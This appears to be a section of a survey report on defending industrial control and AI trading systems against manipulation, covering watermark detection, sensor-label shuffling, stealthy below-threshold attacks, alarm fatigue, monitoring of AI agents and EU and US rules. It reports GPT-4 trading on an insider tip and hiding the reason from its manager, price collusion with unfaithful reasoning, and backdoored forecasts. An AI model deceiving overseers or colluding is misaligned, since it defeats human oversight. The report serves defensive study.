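According to *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020), false sensors can pass the method's two standard tests in the long run only if the average power of their distortion shrinks to zero. This guarantee assumes that the equipment receiving the commands has not been compromised, and it does not rule out a short attack that ends before the tests have collected enough data.

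Huang, Satchidanandan and colleagues (2017), in *An Online Detection Framework for Cyber Attacks on Automatic Generation Control*, simulated watermarking on the system that adjusts generators every few seconds to hold a grid's frequency steady. They added the secret signal in software and tested the readings once a minute. In a grid with ten generators and another with 140 buses, the test flagged replayed readings, noise added by the attacker and an attack that made the frequency unstable, each within about a minute. In the smaller grid, an operator watching the screens might not have noticed the instability for about six minutes after the attack began. The watermark increased the variance of the frequency by only 1.73%.

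Detecting manipulation is harder in real systems. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues, 2017) shows that a badly designed test on a self-driving vehicle cannot distinguish a sensor attack from wind. The theory is also best developed for linear systems, where doubling a command doubles its effect, and *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) notes that extending it to nonlinear systems is not straightforward.

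Manipulation is especially hard to detect when a learned controller works from camera images, because nobody can write down an equation for how the picture should change. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to predict the change and fed the prediction errors into a cumulative-sum test. In their simulation, a robot arm reached for a target while avoiding a person's arm, and an attacker replaced the live video with a recording.

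| | Without watermark | With watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Replays detected only after they began | 0 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| False alarms in runs without an attack | 0 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

The median delay was 1.23 seconds, short enough for an automatic stop to keep the robot at least 3 centimetres from the person in every run. But a robot that raises a false alarm in one run out of five would be hard to use in a factory.

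Engineers can also design a plant so that tampering shows in its output. *Exposing the Invisible* (2026) redesigns part of the control software in the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to a grid. In a test with real control hardware, an attacker changed hidden settings in the software. The inverter kept following the grid's frequency, but its power output shifted noticeably, which revealed the attack.

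### Moving-target defence

False readings can reveal an attack if they are based on an incorrect model of the grid, as in the earlier example with three meters. In moving-target defence, the operator deliberately causes such errors by slightly changing the grid's layout or the electrical properties of its lines, so that false readings that fitted the grid before the change no longer fit. This can make the grid more expensive to run, since power no longer flows along the cheapest routes.

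*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the labels on the grid's sensors rather than changing the grid's settings. A device that gathers the readings swaps the labels before sending the data on, and the control centre swaps them back. An intruder who tries to alter the reading from sensor 7 may instead alter the one from sensor 12. This makes the false data inconsistent, so the residual test can detect the attack.

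The control centre has two ways to undo the shuffle. It can use a secret number shared with the gathering device, which takes about 1.5 milliseconds, or predict what each sensor should read and match the data to the predictions, which takes about 90 milliseconds. However, the secret number can leak. In a test that shuffled 20% of the sensors on a 14-bus grid and assumed the attacker had the secret, the share of stealthy attacks rose from 31% without shuffling to 46%. ROAM therefore combines both methods, using a learned policy to decide how many sensors to shuffle, which ones, and how to recover them.

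The team tested the policy on 500 prepared attacks that it had not trained on, then against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker could observe the grid and how much the policy had last shuffled, but not the new labels. After the defence had adapted to the first version of the attacker, the team retrained the attacker against a frozen copy of the improved defence. Few of the grid studies described earlier retrained the attacker in this way.

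| Simulated grid | Stealthy, prepared attacks | Stealthy, trained attacker | Error at targeted sensors, prepared attacks | Error at targeted sensors, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 2.2% | 2.6% | 15% | 38% |
| 57 buses | 2.9% | 1.8% | 32% | 58% |
| 118 buses | 1.7% | 1.1% | 5% | 21% |

The trained attacker evaded detection about as rarely as the prepared attacks but distorted the control centre's picture of the grid much more. Haider and colleagues put the increase in error at up to 2.6 times, but their results for the largest grid show a fourfold rise, though from a low starting point.

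The study also undercounts stealthy attacks. It counts an altered reading as stealthy only if it reaches the intended sensor and escapes detection, which leaves out undetected changes to other sensors. The residual test missed 6% to 8% of the sensors the trained attacker actually hit. None of the study's five security metrics counts false alarms.

On a real-time simulator connected to one physical sensor and 18 virtual ones, the detection rate reached 83.2% by the end of the session, compared with 93% in the original simulation of the same grid. ROAM reshuffled every three seconds, and the control centre needed an average of 2.6% of that time to catch up with the new labels.

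### Monitoring the model itself

A firm can also monitor what its model does. Even when output bounds block every bad action, a sudden rise in blocked actions is a warning. If a trading program normally breaks its size limit once a week and then breaks it 20 times in one morning, the firm should find out why.

Drift measures compare the model's recent inputs or decisions with those from a trusted period. Suppose a trading agent bought on 30% of days during testing, held on 50% and sold on 20%. If it now buys on 15%, holds on 45% and sells on 40%, a fifth of its decisions have moved from one category to another. An attacker, a falling market or an update to the model may have caused this. A backdoor that changes one decision a month would barely affect the measure.

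To find the cause, a reviewer needs a log of individual decisions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* lists five things a log must contain before anyone can reconstruct a trade:

- the inputs, with the time each arrived
- the agent's stated reasoning
- the intention behind the order
- the version and settings of the model
- any human approval or intervention.

None of the studies it reviewed recorded all five, and the best recorded three.

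The reasoning is the easiest of these to collect and the least reliable. In one experiment covered by the survey, GPT-4 traded on an illegal insider tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager. Records from outside the agent are better evidence. In the NVIDIA example, the agent's records show 3,000 shares while the broker's statement shows 2,800. Comparing such records daily could have exposed the falsified account record in one of the experiments described earlier.

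Reviewers might also look for tampering by rerunning a decision on the same inputs, but this works poorly with language models. One team repeated such runs more than 4,700 times and found that the strongest models gave the same result only 50% to 96% of the time, so a different answer is weak evidence of an attack. Groups of agents are even harder to investigate. In a test on failures outside finance, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

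Researchers have also used probes of a pricing model's internal activity to identify which runs an attacker had influenced, but knowing that a run was influenced did not by itself show which prices were harmful.

### Why most alarms are false

A test can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose software checks a plant once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks. The operator gets about 526 false alarms a year, or ten a week. If one attack happens each year and the software has a 90% chance of catching it, only about one alarm in 585 is real.

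Requiring two tests to agree greatly reduces false alarms if their errors are independent. The chance that both give a false alarm in the same minute is then 0.1% of 0.1%, or one in a million, which means about one false alarm every two years. The table assumes that each test catches 90% of attacks and keeps sounding once it has caught one.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms a year | Chance of catching an attack | Share of alarms that are real |
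|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 526 | 90% | 0.2% |
| Two independent tests in the same minute | 0.5 | 81% | 61% |
| The second independent test up to ten minutes after the first | 6 | 81% | 12% |
| Two tests in the same minute that share a tenth of their false alarms | 53 | 81% | 1.5% |

The second test rules out some false alarms but also misses some attacks that the first test detected. The last row shows how much the benefit of adding a second test depends on the two tests making errors independently. If both tests go wrong in a thunderstorm, or whenever the same network link fails, the second adds far less than in the ideal calculation.

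Requiring both tests to agree also delays the response, because the operator has to wait for the slower one. If that takes ten minutes, the level in a tank that fills at half a metre a minute will have risen by 5 metres. An operator can respond to the first alarm with a minor, reversible step, such as slowing the pump, and shut the plant down only if the second test agrees.

### Staying below the threshold

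The calculations so far assume that attackers don't adapt to the test. An attacker who knows the test can choose the most harmful attack that it won't detect.

In the tank example, an intruder who can calculate the software's predictions could keep the gap just under 4 centimetres a minute and pass the simple check forever, while the false reading drifts by almost 2.4 metres an hour. The cumulative-sum test allows a small initial jump, then a steady gap of only 1.5 centimetres a minute, or 90 centimetres an hour. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes another tactic, in which the intruder attacks for a few minutes, pauses while the total falls, and starts again.

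The harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm is therefore a better measure of a detector than the share of recorded attacks it catches. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* uses "zero-alarm" attacks to measure detectors this way. The measure also helps operators decide how often to take independent readings. If a tank holds 3 metres of water and its sensor can drift by 90 centimetres an hour unnoticed, an attacker needs more than three hours to empty it. A worker who reads a separate gauge every two hours would find the problem in time. With the simple check alone, the tank could be empty in 75 minutes, possibly before the worker's next reading.

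Combining tests limits how far an attacker can shift a reading without being detected. Normal errors fall above and below the prediction about equally often, while an attacker who wants the reading to drift upwards needs most of them on one side. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes a monitor that checks for this imbalance. To avoid detection, the attacker then has to mix in errors of the opposite sign, which would roughly halve the drift that the simple check alone allows.

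Huang and colleagues tested a similar attacker in their grid simulation. The attacker learned the model behind an older detector and kept the false frequency readings just inside the gap that detector permitted. The older detector missed the attack, but the watermark test caught it because the attacker could not copy a signal it did not know.

### How much can people do?

Some events, such as the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal and the replay attack on the robot arm, happen too fast for a person to act on an alarm, so software has to respond first. In the unstable-frequency attack simulated by Huang and colleagues, the watermark alarm came about five minutes before the screens showed anything unusual, which is enough time for a person to telephone a substation or switch off the automatic control. People can help most against slow attacks, such as one that makes a reading drift over several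 days, because they have time to go and look at the equipment.

Staff have limited attention, though. If the 526 false alarms a year each take half an hour to investigate, staff spend 263 hours on them, or more than six working weeks.

Research on alarm fatigue suggests that operators would stop investigating alarms properly if only one in 585 were true. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. Of the 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms the researchers examined, about 89% were false. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), a laboratory experiment, found that the share of alarms most people responded to was about the same as the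 share that were true. Nobody has shown that this pattern holds when only one alarm in 585 is true, but if it did, operators would ignore almost all of them.

Over-reliance is the opposite problem, where people trust a system that has made a mistake. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid missed a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the instruments. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about two-thirds followed it even though the instruments showed otherwise.

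These experiments are old and did not involve industrial operators or AI controllers, but they suggest that having a person approve each action does little unless that person gets few alarms and has separate information to check them against. A manager could test whether staff still respond by occasionally inserting a harmless false reading as a planned exercise.

### Market surveillance

Exchanges, brokers and regulators use software to search for suspicious patterns across many traders at once, including signs of spoofing. This can reveal an attack that the fooled firm has missed. The firm's own orders may look ordinary, but the attacker usually has to buy before the firm's mistake and sell after it, which leaves a record.

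An alert is only useful if somebody acts on it, as the Timber Hill case showed. The evidence may also be split between exchanges, since an attacker could push down a share's price on one and profit from options on another. Haque (2026), in *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance*, reports that AI could help track abuse across instruments and venues.

Regulators adopted more AI for this work in 2026, but there is little public information about the results. In June, the head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said it was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets (Rathi (2026), in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*). The FCA receives a billion rows of data a day, so a test that wrongly flagged one row in a million would produce 1,000 false alerts daily. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory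 Case Reviews* (2026), by October the FCA was also considering agents that would help staff review cases and find gaps in intelligence, while human specialists would make the difficult judgements.

In the United States, the CFTC is turning to AI while its workforce shrinks. FIA, a futures industry association, reports that the agency had 543 full-time staff, down from 708 at the end of fiscal 2024. Its chairman, Michael Selig, told a House committee in April that AI and automation were helping it police markets efficiently. But FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims* reports that the agency's inventory listed only three uses of AI at the time. In October, Selig said the agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports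 that other agencies use AI to monitor traders' exposures and communications.

Experiments give some reason for caution about using language models as monitors. In ReguSim, a simulated market covered in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, language-model monitors relied partly on trader names that revealed each trader's role. Removing those names lowered the monitors' F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by 8 to 18 points. A simple detector trained on labelled examples did better.

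Supervisors have to check trading agents' trades even when they can read the agents' reasoning. In another experiment, the model that colluded most on prices openly stated its cooperative aim, but its reasoning did not faithfully reflect how it made decisions. The model with the most faithful reasoning still charged above competitive prices. Supervisors could look for coordination by measuring how closely different agents' positions move together. The survey found no study that had yet done this for AI agents in a live market.

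## What do governments and regulators ask for, and where do they disagree?

Governments have published detailed advice on AI in infrastructure, but most of it is voluntary, and the main EU duties do not apply until December 2027. Trading firms have followed binding rules on automated orders for years, although regulators wrote those rules before language-model agents existed. Authorities in the two fields disagree about how often a person should approve an AI controller's actions.

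### The 2025 guidance for industrial sites

The most specific advice on AI in OT is the guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published on 3 December 2025. The agencies come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their four principles are that operators should understand AI and how it can fail, decide whether their plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

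Under the second principle, an operator should first check whether an established tool would do the job. The agencies describe a hypothetical company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets its targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. It identifies the risk of replacing equipment too early, which is much less serious than sending a wrong command to a running generator.

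The agencies are more cautious about closed-loop control. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop", because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI already changes the control logic, they recommend adding points at which a person must step in, based on safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the plant's state. In the water tank example, a learned policy might run the pump alone while the level is between 4 and 8 metres, but need a person's approval outside that range or whenever two gauges give conflicting readings.

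The advice is strictest for language models, which the agencies say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT because they can invent plausible but false information. A language model could still work on data sent out of the plant, and the agencies suggest a one-way transfer through an audited staging area. They also want operators to set thresholds for returning to a non-AI system, such as a forecast being wrong by more than 10% for an hour.

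Much of this would help against deliberate attacks as well as accidental faults. Operators should plan for adversarial inputs and poisoned data, have testers attack the AI system, and log its actions under a separate identity. Staff should learn to check the system's output against other sensors or their own senses. Someone who can hear a pump running might notice that the screens show replayed readings.

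All of this is voluntary, and no regulator checks whether anyone follows it. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office IT and that AI may not meet the safety certifications that infrastructure requires.

### Which infrastructure AI does the EU treat as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

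*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the Act's definition of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software intended only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience has no safety function under the new definition.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) give the Commission's non-binding interpretation. The examples below come from the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which draws on those guidelines.

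| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensing in a drinking-water network | Yes |
| Monitoring traffic and adjusting traffic lights | Yes |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution or shutdowns | Yes |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Forecasting electricity demand | No |
| Forecasting grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No |
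| Monitoring a grid's networks for cyberattacks | No |

The third and fourth rows are hard to tell apart because an operator may check an anomaly to decide whether to shut something down.

The sixth row matters more for security. The Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could mislead operators and market participants and affect the grid's stability. It still considers the system's risk low enough to exempt it from the duties, because the forecast is not directly linked to the harm. An attacker needs only an indirect link, as in the simulations by Chen and colleagues described earlier, where a backdoored forecast led an otherwise sound optimiser to cause more voltage violations.

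A reasonable argument for the Commission's approach is that if every forecast were classed as high-risk, suppliers would face heavy costs even where a separate safety system already limits the damage. It makes sense to apply the strictest checks to that safety system, as engineers do in the Simplex architecture. But the argument depends on the safety system having its own trustworthy measurements. Even then, a plant can lose a lot of money without reaching a dangerous state.

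It is unclear whether an energy-saving pump controller counts as high-risk. Its purpose is efficiency, but its failure might leave a town without water, which could bring it under the second half of the definition. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft guidelines exclude optimisation systems that do not directly protect the infrastructure. They also cover an AI system only if its user is an officially designated "critical entity", so the same controller could be high-risk at a large water company and exempt at a small one.

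### What suppliers must do, and when

Article 15 of the Act covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the supplier must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

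Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its behaviour. It requires suppliers, where appropriate, to take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model err. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that a model's output can change unexpectedly for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons. Testing a controller only with noisy or broken sensors therefore does not show that it can withstand an attacker.

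Paragraph 5 covers false data injection less clearly, because the model may respond correctly to the readings it receives. If the intruder got in through a sensor network that the utility runs, the model's supplier could argue that the weakness was outside its product.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure uses above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts.

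Older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model line, so a supplier that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties. Industrial equipment often stays in use for decades, so exempt controllers could be common for a long time. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether regular retraining, like that of Google's cooling policy, would count as a significant design change.

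Suppliers also have no agreed way to show that a system is resilient enough. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows official European standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

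The supplier of an infrastructure system assesses the system itself. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors. National authorities can investigate later, and Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page lists the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to smaller companies.

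### Standards and grid rules in North America

NIST's work on AI in infrastructure is voluntary and at an early stage. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a guide that NIST plans to write. The guide would emphasise resistance to attackers at every stage of a system's life, predictable behaviour, and a gradual loss of performance when something goes wrong. One example in the paper is a robot with several kinds of sensor and a simple fail-safe controller, which resembles the Simplex design.

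Two other NIST drafts cover parts of the same problem. The announcement of the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a September revision of NIST's industrial guide, lists new material on water systems and network monitoring but does not mention AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft taxonomy released on 9 November, classifies attacks on AI agents and the defences against them. The planned infrastructure guide could connect industrial security with AI security.

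The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for companies that operate the high-voltage grid. Certified operators must staff the control rooms that run the grid in real time. NERC's security standards require companies to control access to important computers, track changes to their software and manage risks from suppliers. Regional bodies audit the companies, and penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

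These standards use ordinary computer security to make it harder for an intruder to alter a model or its inputs. NERC did not design them to test whether a learned policy resists adversarial perturbation. They also do not cover most local distribution networks, the setting for much of the research on learned voltage control.

US water utilities face fewer security checks. Federal law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to their electronic systems. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to add cybersecurity to their routine water inspections, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water associations sued.

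### Binding rules for automated trading

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers that send orders to an exchange to have automatic checks. These must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. The broker must control the checks itself instead of leaving them to the customer. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they meet the rule. The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2013 against Knight Capital, which paid a $12 million penalty that was small compared with its trading losses.

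EU rules that took effect in 2018 cover investment firms whose software decides details such as an order's timing, price or size with little or no human involvement. Firms must test their programs, apply limits to orders before sending them and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Firms must also assess their own controls every year and simulate cyberattacks on their systems. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

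Neither set of rules requires a person to approve each order. The AI Act does not add this requirement, because its list of high-risk financial uses covers credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing but not trading.

### Do these rules reach a customer's own agent?

In the United States, the market access rule applies to the broker, whether a person or a program chose the order. If a retail customer's agent places an order that goes to an exchange, the order must pass the checks of the broker that submits it to the exchange. Retail brokers also send many orders to dealers who fill them without using an exchange, and those orders may fall outside this rule.

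The checks the rule requires do little to protect the customer, because the rule is mainly meant to protect the broker and the market. Suppose a false story persuades an agent with $2,000 to buy 1,000 shares of a nearly worthless company at $2 each. The broker's software would not block the order, because the account has enough cash, the order is small and the price matches the last trade. The customer may lose all $2,000, but the broker and the market are safe.

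An ordinary customer in the EU is not an investment firm, and trading through a broker's app does not normally count as direct access to an exchange. If the customer's AI agent makes every decision and the broker only passes the order on, the duties on algorithmic trading seem to apply to neither the customer nor the broker for that order. The exchange must still reject orders that exceed its own price and volume limits.

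Checks on individual orders also miss herding. Each agent in Wang and Saxena's simulated crash held only $30,000 of shares, which most brokers would let a customer sell without question.

### Proposals for AI agents in finance

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden of the Bank of England said regulators must keep asking whether rules that treat all technology alike are still sufficient. She argued that authorities need to know whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

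She suggested guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also suggested building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. For example, an agent might lose some of its reward for selling heavily into a falling market. But firms would have little reason to adopt this voluntarily, because a firm whose agent held back could lose money to rivals whose agents kept selling. The Bank is exploring such measures in simulations, including Project Logos.

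Breeden's remarks on trading focus more on faulty models and herding than on deception. She discussed attackers mainly in the context of break-ins, and asked whether important firms need completely separate backup systems. She also raised the possibility that one institution could take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme.

International bodies are at an earlier stage. On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, began consulting on "sound practices" for adopting AI. Its recommendations are not legally binding, so national authorities decide whether to turn them into rules. A week later, G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks further.

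Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has been less inclined to change the rules, saying in September 2025 that it did not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI and would rely on existing ones, including those that hold senior managers personally accountable. That position is compatible with Breeden's if managers can realistically supervise what the agents do, but she doubts that they can.

### Which duties are binding?

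| Rules or advice | Binding? | Who checks? | Do they address deliberate attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 OT guidance | No | The operator | Yes, including adversarial inputs and poisoned data |
| EU AI Act, infrastructure uses | From 2 December 2027 | The supplier, then national authorities | Yes, including adversarial inputs and poisoned data |
| NIST's planned guide | No | The operator | Yes, according to the outline |
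| NERC's standards | Yes | Regional auditors | Yes, through ordinary computer security |
| US market access rule | Yes | The broker, then regulators | Not specifically, but its limits apply whatever the cause |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | Yes | The firm, then national regulators | Yes, mainly break-ins and market manipulation |

The AI Act is the only binding rule in the table that specifically mentions inputs designed to fool a model, and its duty to address them does not yet apply. The order limits in the trading rules still offer some protection.

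### Should a person approve every action?

The operational technology (OT) agencies want operators to limit what AI can control without a human in the loop, but Breeden doubts that people can realistically approve everything an agent does.

The case for human approval is strongest where mistakes do lasting physical harm. Operators can't easily undo a chemical overdose in drinking water or quickly repair a burnt-out pump. Many industrial decisions are also slow enough for a person to review. Google's cooling policy acted every five minutes, or 288 times a day. At one minute each, approving every action would take nearly five hours a day, but if only the most unusual 5% needed approval, an operator would review about 14 a day. An experienced operator may also know something missing from the model's data, such as that a crew is working on a pipe.

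Approval is much harder in fast markets. A market maker that posts ten orders a second posts 234,000 in a 6.5-hour trading day. At five seconds each, a person would need 325 hours to approve them, and every price would be out of date by the time it reached the exchange. Individual mistakes are also often cheap to reverse. A program that buys 100 shares at $10.05 and sells them at $10.00 loses $5 before fees. A limit on total loss is more useful here than a person checking each order.

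Speed and reversibility are a better guide to when a person should approve a controller's decisions than whether the controller runs a plant or manages investments. Some plants need decisions faster than any person can make them. For example, automatic systems already adjust generators every few seconds to keep a grid's frequency steady. Some financial decisions, however, are slow and irreversible, and a retail investor whose agent trades twice a week has plenty of time to approve each trade, which is the default for the agents in Robinhood's own app.

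| | Time for a person to decide | Too fast for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Usually cheap to undo | Changing a cooling setpoint; buying a widely traded share | A market maker's small orders |
| Costly or impossible to undo | Disconnecting a loaded power line; sending cryptocurrency to an unfamiliar wallet | Controlling a grid's frequency; a rapid run of large orders |

Approval is most valuable in the bottom-left cell, which includes transfers like the one from Grok's wallet. In the bottom-right cell, protection has to come from automatic limits and backup controllers tested beforehand.

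The official positions are also closer than they first appear. The OT agencies ask operators to limit unsupervised control but do not rule it out. Breeden questions whether every action should need approval, which leaves room for requiring it for the most important actions. The AI Act takes a middle course. It requires that people be able to override or stop high-risk systems, but not that they approve each action.

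The remaining disagreement is about how much autonomy to expect. The OT agencies expect a person to take part in important decisions and treat autonomy as an exception that needs safeguards. Breeden expects finance to become more autonomous and wants governance that can cope with it. Each view suits its field, since plant operators can often refuse a new technology, while a central bank has to deal with whatever thousands of firms and customers adopt.

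Neither approach solves the problem of deception by itself. A person who sees the same false readings or headline as the model may well approve the wrong action. Most students in the flying experiment followed bad advice even though they had separate instruments. Checking AI output against other sensors, as the OT agencies advise, gives an approver a better chance of catching the deception, but a retail investor looking at a phone may have no comparable check.

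Approval also affects who is blamed. Breeden lists consent, disputes and liability for mistaken or fraudulent transactions among the unsettled questions about AI agents that make payments. If a customer taps "approve" on a purchase prompted by a false story, the broker can cite that approval, even though the customer had no practical way to tell that the story was false.
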